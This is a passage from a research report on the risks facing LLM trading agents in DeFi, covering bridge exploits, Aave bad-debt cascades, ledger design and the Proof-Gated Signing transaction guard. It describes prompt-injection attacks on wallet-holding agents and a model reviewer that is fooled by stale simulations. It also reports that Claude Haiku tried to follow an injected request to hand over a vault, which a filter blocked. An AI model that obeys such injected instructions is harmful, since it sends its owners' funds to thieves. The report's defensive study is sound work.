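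If that is correct, the default setting doesn't fully explain KelpDAO's choice, but that doesn't excuse LayerZero, whose verifier signed the false message. The setting was also common, with 47% of active LayerZero applications still using one verifier, according to an analysis cited by The Defiant. LayerZero no longer lets its own verifier be the only one on a route, but an application can still rely on a single verifier run by someone else.

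Wang and colleagues count the attack as a verification flaw because the contract accepted false data, while Ahmadvand and colleagues count it as a set-up failure because the code did what KelpDAO had configured it to do. OpenZeppelin, a firm that sells both audits and continuing reviews, agrees that a normal code audit wouldn't have caught the problem. An agent could have caught at least part of it, because the single-verifier setting was public on the blockchain before the attack.

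### Why a fake deposit looks real

Unlike a swap in a pool, a bridge deposit isn't atomic, so the network won't cancel it if the payout never comes. To deposit 3,000 USDC in a genuine bridge from Ethereum to Base, the agent grants an allowance and calls a function with a name such as "deposit". Its balance falls by 3,000 USDC and the network reports success. A thief can write a contract with the same function name that takes the same amount and records the same kind of event. Simulating either deposit shows 3,000 USDC leaving and nothing coming back. Only the genuine deposit leads to a payout on Base, and nothing in the Ethereum transaction proves that the payout will come.

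Before sending, the agent has to recognise the bridge by its contract address. In August 2022, attackers hijacked part of Celer's cBridge website and sent visitors to malicious contracts. Celer's real contracts and signers were unaffected, but users lost about $235,000. An agent would have lost money in the same way if it had copied the address from the site or from a memory planted by an attacker.

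### Sending a transfer

The owner can build the following steps into ordinary code, so that the model only proposes the asset, the amount and the destination.

1. Take every address from a maintained list. The list should give the deposit contract, its counterpart on the other chain and the token's address on both. The owner compiles it from the bridge's official records, checks it against a second source and reviews it whenever the bridge announces a change. The agent can read the list but not edit it.

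2. Read the verifier settings for this route and direction. On LayerZero, the settings on the receiving side decide which messages get through, so those are the ones to check. Refuse a route that needs only one verifier. Several addresses don't prove independence, as in the 2025 attack on the Shibarium bridge, where one cloud account held ten of the twelve validator keys. Repeat the check just before a large transfer, because settings can change quickly. At DIMO, a smaller bridge, the theft came 24 seconds after the attacker replaced the code.

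3. Check limits and liquidity. If the agent sends 30,000 USDC to a bridge whose pool on Base has only 20,000, the transfer may wait, fail or pay out badly. The agent should set a minimum output where the bridge permits one. It also needs some ETH on Base for gas, or it may be unable to use the USDC after it arrives.

4. On a new route, send a small amount first, such as 20 USDC. This tests the recipient's address, which is a common source of mistakes because a smart-contract wallet may have a different address on another chain, or not exist there yet. It doesn't test whether a larger amount fits within the bridge's limits. Nor does it prove honesty, since a thief can pay out 20 USDC to attract 30,000, much as JaredFromSubway's attacker let the bot's first trades succeed. An arbitrage agent has no time to test before each trade, so it should test its routes in advance and again after any change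 in their settings.

5. Send the full amount with an exact allowance, and record the transfer's identifier. Until it arrives, the agent's records should show the money as in transit. If they show it as already on Base, the agent may try to spend it. If they leave it out, a rebalancing agent will think the portfolio has shrunk and trade to correct it.

6. Confirm arrival on the destination chain. A "completed" message on the bridge's website isn't enough. The agent should query Base through a data provider that the bridge doesn't run, find the payment that belongs to this transfer, and check the token's address and the amount. For a large sum it should also wait until that payment is final.

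7. Never resend while the first transfer is unresolved. A transfer is resolved when the money has arrived, when a refund is final on the source chain, or when the original deposit can no longer take effect. A timeout doesn't resolve anything.

The last rule prevents an easy programming mistake. Suppose a bridge usually takes three minutes, and the agent sends another 3,000 USDC whenever a transfer hasn't arrived after five. If the bridge's operators pause it, the agent makes its eleventh deposit after 50 minutes, and all 33,000 USDC in the original portfolio is stuck. The bridge won't accept the same message twice, but that doesn't help because each deposit creates a new message. If the bridge resumes, all eleven transfers arrive, putting 33,000 USDC on Base instead of the intended 3,000.

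Some bridges let anyone retry delivery of an existing message if the payout fails, for example because the gas limit was too low. The retry uses the same identifier, so a properly built bridge still pays only once. If the transfer can't be delivered this way, the agent should stop using the route and send a person an alert containing the identifier and the transaction records from both chains.

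## How an error or loss on one chain reaches others

An agent's mistake on one chain can disrupt its next actions on another. Losses the agent did not cause can also reach it through the tokens, loans and prices it shares with other users. Better record-keeping prevents much of the damage from the agent's own mistakes, but an agent with perfect records could still have lost access to its money after the KelpDAO theft.

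### How small faults add up

Moving funds between chains takes about eight steps: read the balances on both chains, decide the amount, convert it into the token's units, grant the allowance, make the deposit, confirm the arrival, invest the funds and record the result. If each step goes right 99% of the time, all eight go right in 0.99⁸, or 92.3%, of moves. An agent that makes 120 moves a month would get about nine of them wrong. At 99.9% per step, it would get about one wrong.

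This calculation treats the steps as independent, which overstates the agent's reliability, because a step that follows a fault is rarely still 99% reliable. An agent that misreads a balance will usually choose the wrong amount, send it and record it, so one fault causes three more. The moves aren't independent of each other either. A wrong setting for one token breaks every transfer of that token until someone corrects it, so all nine bad moves may happen on the same afternoon.

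Language models can also get worse after a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when they can see their own earlier ones, and that telling them to check their work didn't fully fix this. If seeing old errors cut the reliability of each step from 99% to 98%, 18 moves a month would go wrong instead of nine. Showing the model only its most recent steps helped significantly, but an agent waiting for a transfer can't safely forget its earlier steps, as the model in that test could. The tests used models from 2025, so the size of the effect in a current trading agent is unknown.

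### One fault becomes several

Suppose an agent holds 10 ETH, at $3,000 each, and 30,000 USDC, and sends 6,000 of the USDC from Ethereum to Base. Until the agent's data provider shows the transferred USDC on Base, the agent values its portfolio at $54,000 instead of $60,000, so it sells 1 ETH to restore an even split between ETH and USDC. When the 6,000 USDC appears, the agent has 9 ETH and 33,000 USDC, so it buys the ETH back. At a pool fee of 0.3%, the two trades cost $18. If this happened on all 120 moves in a month, the agent would waste $2,160, or 3.6% of the portfolio, even though each trade would look correct in its log.

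Differences in token decimals can cause similar trouble. USDC has six decimal places on Ethereum and Base, but the dollar tokens in common use on BNB Chain have 18. Suppose the agent moves $6,000 to BNB Chain and, still assuming six decimals, deposits six billion units with a lender, which is six billionths of a dollar. The call succeeds, and the agent records a deposit of $6,000. The next morning, a data provider correctly reports that the wallet still holds $6,000. The agent counts the same money twice, values its portfolio at $66,000 and buys $3,000 of ETH that it doesn't need.

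An automatic retry would make the late balance worse. If the agent sends another 6,000 USDC and both transfers arrive, Base holds twice what the owner wanted, so the agent starts a third transfer to send half of it back. That transfer takes another eight steps and has its own 7.7% chance of going wrong. Retries can also cause errors on a single chain. If a data provider passes on a swap and then immediately times out, an agent that builds a new transaction may swap twice.

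### From a robbed bridge to a lender

The rsETH stolen from KelpDAO's bridge caused most of its damage at Aave, which let people borrow WETH against the token at close to its full value. The attacker posted 89,567 of the stolen tokens, worth $221.4 million, as collateral on Aave's Ethereum and Arbitrum markets rather than selling them. They then borrowed 82,650 WETH, worth $190.9 million, and $2.3 million in wstETH, according to Aave.

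Aave's contracts worked as designed, but they still valued rsETH at its old rate. A price alarm wouldn't have helped much because, as Li and Xu point out, tokens created without backing cost nothing, so their owner can borrow against them before the price falls. Aave began freezing rsETH at about 19:00 UTC, 85 minutes after the theft.

KelpDAO had not yet said who would bear the loss, so Aave modelled two outcomes. Other chains had 152,577 copies of rsETH, but the escrow behind them held only 40,373 tokens after KelpDAO recovered some, which left 112,204 copies without backing. If all rsETH on every chain shared the loss, it would be spread over the original supply of 629,689 plus the 112,204 unbacked copies, and each token would lose 112,204 ÷ 741,893, or 15.12%, of its value. If only the copies outside Ethereum bore the loss, each would lose 112,204 ÷ 152,577, or 73.54%, of its value.

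Aave's bad debt would be $123.7 million if all rsETH holders shared the loss and $230.1 million if only holders on the other chains bore it, although holders would lose 112,204 tokens' worth in total in both cases. To see why, suppose an agent builds a leveraged position with 10 ETH of its own. It buys rsETH, borrows WETH worth 90% of it, buys more rsETH and repeats this until it holds rsETH worth 100 ETH and owes 90 WETH. The table ignores the liquidator's bonus.

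| Outcome | Collateral left | Agent loses | Aave's lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rsETH shares the loss | 84.88 ETH | 10 ETH | 5.12 ETH |
| Only other chains bear it, agent on Arbitrum | 26.46 ETH | 10 ETH | 63.54 ETH |
| Only other chains bear it, agent on Ethereum | 100 ETH | Nothing | Nothing |

Lenders lose only the part of a loss that exceeds the borrower's own stake. A 15% loss spread over many positions uses up many borrowers' stakes, while a 74% loss on a few positions far exceeds the stakes behind them.

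All WETH depositors in an Aave market share that market's bad debt, even if they have never used rsETH. Aave estimated the following shortfalls, as a share of WETH deposits.

| Market | All rsETH shares the loss | Only other chains bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 1.54% | None |
| Arbitrum | 3.11% | 26.67% |
| Base | 3.00% | 23.28% |
| Mantle | 9.54% | 71.45% |

For Aave's WETH pool on Mantle to lose 71.45%, borrowers must have taken almost all of its WETH against rsETH. Even a loan of 95% of the collateral's value, the highest in Aave's model, loses only 72% if the collateral falls to 26.46% of its old price. An agent that listed its deposit there as "WETH at Aave" was therefore in effect lending to rsETH holders. Li and Xu give a general limit on losses in markets that keep using an old price p̂ and lend up to a share λ of it. If the token's market price falls to p, depositors can lose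 at most 1 − p/(λp̂) of their money.

### Why WETH depositors couldn't withdraw

A depositor in a WETH lending pool has a claim on whatever WETH the pool has left. The attacker borrowed about 53,000 WETH from the Ethereum pool, equal to 2% of the deposits still there on April 20, but this was only a small part of what left the pool. Other depositors withdrew the rest because, as in a vault that has made a loss, those who left first were better off. By Sunday morning, the day after the theft, $5.4 billion in ETH and WETH had left Aave (Russo, 2026, *Kelp DAO Loses $293M in Bridge Exploit*). On April 20, WETH pools on five chains had lent out nearly everything and had less than $20 each left to withdraw.

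The shortage then spread to other tokens, because depositors who couldn't withdraw their WETH could still borrow stablecoins against it and leave with those. Oramas (2026) reported in *Aave Hit by $15B Outflows* that Aave's stablecoin pools also reached full utilisation. Aave froze WETH on April 20, partly to keep the strain from reaching other pools.

When all the WETH in Aave's smaller markets was lent out, borrowers' interest rose to between 8.5% and 10.5% a year, until Aave cut it to 3%. At 8.5%, a borrower who owes 90 WETH on 10 ETH of their own money pays 7.65 ETH a year, even if the collateral is a sound staking token. The cut helped borrowers but reduced the earnings of depositors who could not withdraw. One user who had never held rsETH but could not withdraw ETH on Base wrote under the incident report on Aave's forum that their positions were becoming risky.

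A large fall in the price of ETH would have made all of this worse, because liquidators need to sell the collateral they seize and can't get WETH from an empty pool. The price hardly moved, but Aave estimated that a 50% drop would leave about $100.8 million in further bad debt on its Ethereum market.

A yield-seeking agent would have seen an established lender offering an unusually high rate on WETH. If it had deposited, it might have been unable to withdraw the next day. An agent planning its next move shouldn't count money in a fully borrowed pool as available.

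Morpho's chief executive told Russo that its exposure was about $1 million in two isolated markets. In such markets, only lenders who accepted rsETH as collateral bear its bad debt. But the xUSD collapse showed that isolation doesn't protect those lenders or prevent panic in other markets.

### What automated vaults and AI agents did

There is little evidence on how automated investors behaved that weekend. Russo reports that the vault platform Upshift and the lenders SparkLend and Fluid froze rsETH within hours, but does not say what Upshift's vaults bought or sold.

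*DeFi Yield Aggregators* (Kitzler, Zarinehbaf Asadi and colleagues, 2026) traces the investments of two automated vaults, using data that end in May 2025, and shows what exposure such vaults can build up. Users put $54.0 million into a vault run by Cian, which used flash loans to build leveraged positions on Aave much like the one above, but with staked ETH. It earned 4.22% a year, while a simpler USDC vault run by Yearn earned 5.41%. Kitzler and colleagues conclude that a complex strategy adds risk without necessarily adding return. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because one vault earned ETH and the other earned dollars.

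No one appears to have published an account of an LLM agent's trades during the rsETH crisis. The 2026 survey by Mao and colleagues excludes cross-chain operations, and its 12 attack routes run between layers of a single agent's system, such as from its prompt to its wallet. For now, an agent's owner has to reason from what happened to depositors in general.

### How the losses were settled

Neither of Aave's modelled outcomes happened, because other projects helped to replace the missing backing. *rsETH Incident Funding Update* (TokenLogic, 2026) put the original shortfall at 163,183 ETH, of which about 88,000 ETH was already recovered or recoverable. This included 30,766 ETH that Arbitrum's Security Council, an emergency committee, had frozen. A coalition called DeFi United sought to raise the other 75,000 ETH. TokenLogic asked Aave's token holders to contribute 25,000 ETH, and Mantle's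 *MIP-34* (2026) authorised a loan of up to 30,000 ETH.

On May 6, Aave liquidated the attacker's loans. Its token holders first had to approve a change in the price that its contracts used for rsETH, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026). These liquidations and others at Compound, another lender, recovered 106,993 rsETH. Under a proposal from Aave (2026), DeFi United was to cover the remaining 5,211 or so with ETH. Aave later let people borrow against WETH again on six markets, The Defiant's *Aave Restores WETH LTV Ratios Across Multiple Networks* reports.

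It is less clear whether anyone has repaid Aave's WETH pools. In an ordinary liquidation, the liquidator repays the borrowed asset. Here, according to a November 2026 study by Li and Xu, the seized rsETH restored the token's backing but returned no WETH to the pools. When they valued the losses, the full deficit of about 82,800 WETH and 821 wstETH remained. They put the loss at $195.3 million, all of it borne by Aave's depositors, while rsETH holders had no lasting loss. Aave's proposal to reopen WETH borrowing depended on DeFi United's money covering the bad debt, but it doesn't confirm that this happened. Normal withdrawals wouldn't prove it either, because a pool with spare WETH can pay them even if it owes more than it can ever collect.

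People who held terrorism judgments against North Korea and Iran also claimed the 30,766 frozen ETH in court, because investigators had blamed North Korean hackers for the theft. A New York court allowed Arbitrum's token holders to vote on sending the ETH to Aave's company, but the case continued, according to The Defiant.

On Aave's forum, Robby Greenfield supported the rescue but wanted Aave to commit to stricter collateral rules before paying for it. Replying to TokenLogic, he argued that Aave should never have lent up to 93% against a token whose bridge relied on a single verifier, and proposed a limit of 50%. Under that limit, the agent in the example above could have used its 10 ETH to build a position of only 20 ETH of rsETH and 10 WETH of debt. Its lenders would have lost nothing if the loss were spread across all rsETH, and 4.71 ETH instead of 63.54 ETH in the Arbitrum case. The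 limit would also have roughly halved what the attacker could borrow. Another user replied that it was better to rescue depositors first and reform afterwards.

### Keeping a failure in one place

An owner can limit the loss from any one failure by capping the agent's exposure to each chain and each underlying asset. A cap based only on token names misses much of the exposure, as in this $60,000 portfolio.

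| Holding | Value | Also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ETH in a wallet on Ethereum | $18,000 | Nothing else |
| WETH at Aave on Mantle | $12,000 | Mantle, its bridge, Aave, rsETH |
| rsETH on Base | $6,000 | Base, KelpDAO and its bridge |
| USDC at Aave on Base | $24,000 | Base, Aave, the token's issuer |

The portfolio holds only 10% in rsETH directly, but the deposit on Mantle raises its total exposure to 30%. If only the chains outside Ethereum had borne the loss, the owner would have lost about $8,600 on Mantle and $4,400 on the directly held rsETH, or 22% of the portfolio. A 15% cap on direct and indirect rsETH exposure combined would have prevented this allocation.

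The separate cap for each chain limits the damage from a halted network or a failed bridge. Spreading one token over five chains doesn't limit it in the same way. Ahmadvand and colleagues warn that if all copies of a token share one backing, the token is only as safe as its weakest deployment. For example, a holder of rsETH on Base depended on the Unichain route without ever using it. Using more chains also means more transfers and more faults, so a small portfolio is usually better off on one or two.

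Ahmadvand and colleagues recommend limiting how fast money can leave a bridge, and an owner can limit an agent the same way on each chain. If the agent may send C at once and this allowance refills at a rate r, it can send at most C + rt when it is stopped a time t after a fault begins. With an allowance of 3,000 USDC that refills at 3,000 a day, an agent stopped eight hours after the fault begins can send at most 4,000 USDC.

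The agent needs one ledger for all chains. Ordinary software should keep the ledger, and the model should be able to read it but not edit it. Each entry should give the chain, the token's contract, the amount in the contract's own units and the number of decimals. Every dollar should be in exactly one state: available, reserved for a task, in transit or stranded. A transfer then changes the total only by its fees. If the total changes by more than that, the software should block new moves until it has checked the ledger against the chains. The ledger also lets the model start each move from a short prompt instead of a long history that includes old errors.

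Every step should be safe to repeat. The software can give each move an identifier, save it before sending anything, and check what happened before retrying. On a single chain, a retry can reuse the first transaction's sequence number, so that the network accepts only one of the two. Setting an allowance to 6,000 USDC is safe to repeat, unlike increasing it by 6,000, which would add 12,000 if done twice. The instruction "bring Base up to 6,000 USDC" is safe to repeat only if the agent counts money already on its way.

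Some moves will still stop halfway, for instance when USDC reaches Base and the lender there has frozen deposits. The owner should decide in advance where to keep stalled funds on each chain, usually in the agent's own wallet as USDC or ETH, with enough gas for a later transfer. The agent should leave the money there and alert the owner instead of looking for another lender. If WETH is stuck in a full pool, the agent can't move it to the wallet, so the ledger should mark the deposit as stranded and value it cautiously, but still count it in the portfolio. Otherwise the agent will sell other assets to make up for the missing WETH, just as it sold 1 ETH while its USDC was in transit.

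## Checking a transaction before it is signed

By the time a transaction reaches the signing service, the model has chosen a trade and ordinary code has turned it into exact calls and amounts. The service can still refuse to sign at no cost.

### Four kinds of check

The simplest check is a list of permitted contracts and recipients, which several of the wallets described earlier offer. It requires no price data, and prompt injection can't change it. But it doesn't cover the terms of a trade, so a purchase from a listed pool at twice the market price would pass.

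A simulation runs the transaction on a private copy of the blockchain and reports how the wallet's balances would change. This catches a fake pool that quotes a fair price and then pays out 1% of it. It can miss a contract that detects the simulation and behaves harmlessly until the real transaction, a trick that MetaMask's *What are transaction simulations?* calls a red-pill attack.

An owner can also have a second language model compare the transaction with the task. This may catch a payment that has nothing to do with the task, which a simulation can't do. But the model relies on names and labels, and a fake bridge can copy those of a real one.

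The remaining option is to enforce conditions when the transaction executes. This requires a smart contract wallet, which runs the calls, compares balances before and after, and cancels everything if the result falls short of a stated minimum. A slippage limit enforces such a minimum for one token in one trade.

### State drift

The list, the simulation and the model reviewer all check a transaction before it executes. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) argues that this makes all three vulnerable to state drift, in which the blockchain changes between the check and the execution.

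Suppose the agent wants to buy ETH with 3,000 USDC, and the simulation returns 0.9901 ETH. Before a block includes the transaction, the pool's administrator replaces the pool's code with a version that keeps the USDC and pays nothing. The pool's address is still on the list, and the simulation and the reviewer's description were accurate when the guard approved the trade. A token's owner can do similar damage by raising its transfer fee, and a sandwich attacker can do it just by trading first.

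Thieves have exploited the gap between simulation and execution to steal from people. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a phishing site that offered a small "claim" of ETH. The victim's wallet simulated the claim and showed a tiny gain. The thieves then changed the contract's state, the victim signed about 30 seconds later, and the transaction took 143.45 ETH, worth about $461,000. Scam Sniffer recommends repeating the simulation just before signing, which could have exposed this change but wouldn't expose one made after signing.

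A transaction can pass a check and become unsafe before it executes, a kind of flaw programmers have long called "time of check to time of use". In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this flaw in LLM agents on 66 everyday tasks and cut the time available to an attacker by 95%. Shortening the time between check and use helps less on a blockchain, because an attacker who controls the order of transactions only needs to put one ahead of the agent's.

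Drift is also common when nobody is attacking. Heimbach and Babel (2026), in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, re-ran millions of transactions from September 2025 on slightly older states of the blockchain. The estimated gas changed from one state to another for 46.0% of transactions on Base and 13.9% on Ethereum. When DeFi transactions were re-run on the state at the end of the previous block, 63.8% of the values they wrote to storage on Base, such as a pool's reserves, and 68.1% on Ethereum matched those from the real execution. On a state five blocks older, 43.3% and 51.8% matched. Five blocks take about ten seconds on Base and a minute on Ethereum.

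Most of these differences are harmless, since even a one-cent difference in a reserve counts as a mismatch. The figures show that a simulation rarely predicts a DeFi trade exactly, but they don't measure how often drift costs anyone money. A guard therefore needs to accept changes within a set limit rather than require an exact match.

### How Proof-Gated Signing works

Ghosh's method combines simulation with conditions that the wallet enforces. A program called the guard controls the signing key, so the agent can only propose transactions. The guard goes through five steps for each proposal.

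1. Simulate. It runs the proposed calls on a local copy of the blockchain and then undoes them.
2. Extract the effects. It records changes in the wallet's balances, payments to listed payees, remaining allowances and the ownership of any contracts the wallet owns. It refuses immediately if money goes to an unlisted personal account, an untrusted spender keeps an allowance, a contract changes owner, or a token without a known price moves.
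3. Test the loss. It searches for any combination of prices, within 0.5% of the oracle's, at which the transaction would lose more than the owner's policy permits. If it finds one, it refuses and reports those prices.
4. Attach conditions. The wallet may not send more than in the simulation, and it must receive at least 99% of what the simulation showed. Listed payees must receive their full credited amounts, allowances may not exceed their simulated values, and owners may not change. The guard then proves that every outcome meeting these conditions also satisfies the loss policy. If the 1% tolerance leaves too much room, it demands the full simulated amount, and if that isn't enough, it refuses.
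5. Execute or cancel. The wallet runs the calls and checks the conditions in one atomic transaction, so a failed condition cancels everything.

The loss policy lets the agent pay normal trading costs but not give value away. For each asset, let Δ be the change in the wallet's balance, which is negative if the balance falls. Let π be the amount credited as payment to listed payees, and p the price. Summing over all assets with a known price,

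L = −Σ (Δ + π) p

V = Σ (max(−Δ, 0) − π) p.

L is the loss that payments don't explain, and V is the value the wallet sends out other than as payments. If the agent pays 1,000 USDC to a listed payee, Δ is −1,000 and π is 1,000, so L is zero. The guard accepts a transaction if, at every price in the band,

L ≤ sV + f and W + L ≤ W_max.

In Ghosh's tests, s is 3% and f is $25, so a transaction may lose up to 3% of what it sends plus $25. W is the loss so far in the session, and W_max, the limit on that loss, is $5,000.

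### The policy applied to one purchase

Suppose the guard checks the purchase from the first section, in which 3,000 USDC buys 0.9901 ETH before the pool's fee. The worst prices in the band are $1.005 for USDC and $2,985 for ETH. At those prices, the agent sends USDC worth $3,015 and is allowed to lose up to 3% of that plus $25, or $115.45.

| Outcome | ETH received | Loss at normal prices | Loss at the worst prices |
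|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.9901 | $29.70 | $59.55 |
| Least the wallet will accept | 0.9802 | $59.41 | $89.11 |
| After the sandwich attack from the first section | 0.9707 | $87.95 | $117.51 |

The guard signs the transaction because the loss would stay below $115.45 even if the agent received the smallest acceptable amount of ETH. If the sandwich attacker then buys first, the agent would receive only 0.9707 ETH, so the wallet cancels the purchase.

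An order ten times as large would buy 9.09 ETH for 30,000 USDC, a loss of about $2,700. The policy permits a loss of about $930, so the guard blocks the order. A slippage limit set half a percent below the pool's quote would let this trade through, because the quote already includes the order's effect on the price.

LLMs often make this mistake when they write trading instructions. In *DeFiFlowBench*, Kumar, Arora and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, turn 75 plain-language requests into DeFi workflows. They ran the resulting trades against a test pool and counted a trade as unsafe if the order itself moved the price by more than 5%. With ordinary prompts, each set of workflows produced 14 to 19 unsafe trades. Their repair program, Koan-Safe, adds missing protections, including a maximum price impact. The same drafts led to 14 to 17 unsafe trades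 with that step switched off and none with it on. But Koan-Safe doesn't change existing limits, so a workflow that already permits a huge price impact can still make an unsafe trade. A separate cap fixed this in a further 36 test cases.

### Results on 260 scenarios

Ghosh wrote 140 harmful scenarios in 14 groups and 120 honest ones in 12 groups. The attacks ranged from invoices with an attacker's address to pools whose code changed after the check. A scenario counted as harmful if, with no defence in place, more than a dollar reached an attacker or an address nobody can spend from, or if the attacker took over the wallet's vault.

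| Check | Harmful scenarios prevented | Honest scenarios passed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Permitted list | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation with the loss policy | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing without the payee condition | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

State drift explains most of the differences. In 50 of the 140 attacks, something changed between the check and the execution. The simulation missed all 50, and the list missed 40. The list stopped the other ten only because it didn't include the pool that the attacker later altered. Under Proof-Gated Signing, attackers gained nothing in any of the 50. The wallet cancelled 40 of these transactions. In the other ten, the attacker read the conditions in the pending transaction and traded ahead of the agent as far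 as those conditions permitted, but found no profitable way to do it.

That last result depends on the test's pools, whose fees made small sandwich attacks unprofitable. In general, an attacker who reads the conditions can take up to about 1% of what the agent was due to receive, or $30 on the 3,000 USDC purchase. Choosing the tolerance involves the same trade-off as choosing a slippage limit.

The condition on payees exists because an audit found a flaw in Ghosh's first version, which assumed that the payee received the amount the agent meant to pay. An attacker who controlled a token's contract could raise its transfer fee after the check and divert most of a payment. The wallet still sent exactly the simulated amount, so checking its own balance did not reveal the theft. In ten such attacks, the attacker took between 30% and 90% of each payment unless the wallet also checked what the payee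 received.

The nine attacks that Proof-Gated Signing failed to prevent were all slow drains. The agent made 20 to 30 swaps in a rigged pool, losing about 1.8% on each, within the 3% limit. The session budget stopped the losses at $4,530 to $4,760, about 0.25% of the roughly $1.85 million in Ghosh's test wallet. For a $60,000 portfolio, a $5,000 budget would permit a loss of about 8% per session, and twelve sessions could empty the wallet. A budget in the same proportion as Ghosh's would be about $160, but four purchases like the one above would use it up.

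The permitted list stopped all nine slow drains because the dishonest pool wasn't on it. Going by the results for each group, the list and Proof-Gated Signing together would have stopped all 140 attacks. They would also have refused 20 of the 120 honest scenarios, all of them swaps in a sound pool that the owner hadn't listed. A slow drain through a listed pool would get past both checks until it reached the session budget.

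### What Proof-Gated Signing costs an honest agent

The three honest scenarios that Proof-Gated Signing refused were swaps of $100,000 to $117,000 that cost 2.2% to 2.6%, under the 3% limit. They failed because the guard calculates with the worst prices in the band, which uses up about one percentage point of the limit. Large trades that cost more than about 2% are therefore refused. For those that cost between about 1% and 2%, the guard has no room for its tolerance and requires the full simulated amount, so the wallet will cancel the transaction if anyone moves the price even slightly against the agent.

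Long sessions caused more refusals. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 honest transactions each, and 183 of the 200 passed. Nine of the 17 refusals came from the session budget, which counts ordinary trading costs as losses. When nothing brought the pools' prices back in line with the oracle's, only 155 passed. An agent's honest transactions could be refused for the same reason in a market crash.

The conditions added a median of 41,000 gas to each transaction. Ghosh estimates that this costs about $1 with ETH at $2,500 and gas at 10 gwei, a moderate price on Ethereum. The guard took a median of 0.16 seconds to decide, which is fast enough for rebalancing but is more than half the time between blocks on Arbitrum.

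### What a model reviewer catches and misses

Ghosh also tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a reviewer on 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. The model received the owner's task and the decoded calls, with labels for known addresses. In a second version, it also received the simulated effects. It prevented 58.3% of the attacks in both versions, compared with 93.3% for Proof-Gated Signing on the same subset. The table shows how many of the five attacks of each kind the checks prevented.

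| Attack | List | Simulation | Reviewer | Reviewer with simulation | Proof-Gated Signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice with the attacker's address | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Fake pool | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Sandwich attack | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Pool altered after the check | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Token fee raised after the check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Fake bridge | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow drain | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

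The simulation helped the reviewer recognise fake pools, but it made the reviewer more willing to approve the pool that the attacker later altered. The reviewer approved all five transactions involving that pool when it had the simulation, compared with two without it, because the simulation ran before the change and looked clean. Five cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and other models might behave differently, but these cases show that an accurate simulation can mislead a reviewer if the pool changes afterwards.

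The reviewer did notice risks before they caused harm. The agent had left five swaps open to a sandwich attack by setting the minimum output to zero, and the reviewer refused all five. It also, reasonably, refused five harmless swaps with the same setting. It passed 98% of honest scenarios when it saw the simulation, up from 85% without it. An owner could use a reviewer to stop risky proposals and use conditions to limit the damage from those it approves.

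### Claude agents with a wallet

Scripts proposed the transactions in the 260 scenarios. Ghosh also ran 20 episodes in which a model operated the wallet, giving Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku the same ten tasks. Six of the tasks contained an injected instruction, so 12 of the 20 episodes included an attempt to mislead the agent.

Eight of the twelve attacks failed because the agent did not carry them out. Both models ignored a false invoice and an advertised fake pool, and neither paid an invented fee, though Haiku gave up on that task. Opus also refused a fake token giveaway and a request to hand over ownership of the vault. Haiku reported trying to go along with both, but a safety filter in the software running it blocked the attempts before they reached the guard.

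Both models proposed a deposit into a fake bridge that they had found in documentation. Proof-Gated Signing and the permitted list both rejected it. In the scripted version of this attack, the model reviewer approved the deposit every time.

Each model attempted each task only once, and Ghosh had told the agents they were on a test network, which may have made them more or less careful. The episodes show which attack is hard for a capable model to recognise, but they can't provide a reliable success rate.

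### Limits of Ghosh's evidence

Proof-Gated Signing would refuse a real bridge as well as a fake one, because deposits into both look the same in a simulation. The owner has to list each trusted bridge as an exception, and whether the guard blocks a fake one depends on that list. As written, the policy would also treat repaying a loan as a loss, because it counts the USDC going out but not the debt it pays off. An agent that borrows needs an exception for repayments too.

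Ghosh, an independent researcher working alone, designed both the method and the attacks behind the 93.6% figure. Measuring harm by attackers' balances instead of by the policy makes the test fairer, as does including attacks designed to get around the guard. But the pools used the simple x · y = k design, the oracle's prices never moved, and Ghosh didn't replay any real thefts. A second run reproduced all 1,300 results, which shows that the software is consistent but not that it would do as well against other attackers.

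Counting attackers' gains also leaves out attacks that only obstruct. *On Identifying Sound Conditions for Frontrunning Resistance* (Holler, Dübler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 393 flaws in published audits that let someone interfere with a user's transaction by acting ahead of it. In 55% of them, the attacker would make no immediate profit. Someone who repeatedly triggers an agent's conditions can stop it from trading and waste its gas without taking any of its money. Holler and colleagues' software uses a contract's code to work out which conditions a user should attach, while Ghosh's guard works from the wallet's balances.

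The conditions also depend on how the wallet measures balances. Consensys Diligence's audit of related wallet code, *MetaMask Delegation Framework* (2024), warned that comparing balances before and after a call is risky if another call can run in between. For example, one incoming payment might then satisfy two separate checks. Ghosh's guarantee also assumes that tokens report balances correctly, that real prices stay within the band, and that the agent can't reach the key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* proposes enforcing the last assumption by having the signing service release a signature only after it verifies a record of the policy check.

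Ghosh's guard is a research prototype, but MetaMask's browser extension has a related feature for smart accounts called "Added protection". It simulates the transaction and cancels it on the blockchain if the real result doesn't match. MetaMask turns the feature on by default for contracts it doesn't trust. The feature protects against drift and red-pill attacks, but it enforces the simulated result and not a loss policy, so a trade with a large loss will still go through if the simulation showed the same loss. The simulation runs on MetaMask's server, so the protection isn't available if the user has switched off the wallet's connection to that server.

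### Signatures that bypass the check

A wallet can also sign messages that aren't transactions. Someone else submits them later, so they never pass through Proof-Gated Signing, and Ghosh says they need a separate check.

A permit, a signed message that grants a token allowance, can leave funds at risk after its deadline. Suppose an agent buys a coffee subscription for 25 USDC and the wallet signs a permit with the right merchant, amount and token, and a deadline of Friday. A simulation shows no change in the wallet's balance. The deadline only limits when someone can submit the permit, and the allowance doesn't expire, so anyone who steals the merchant's key next month can send the 25 USDC to any address.

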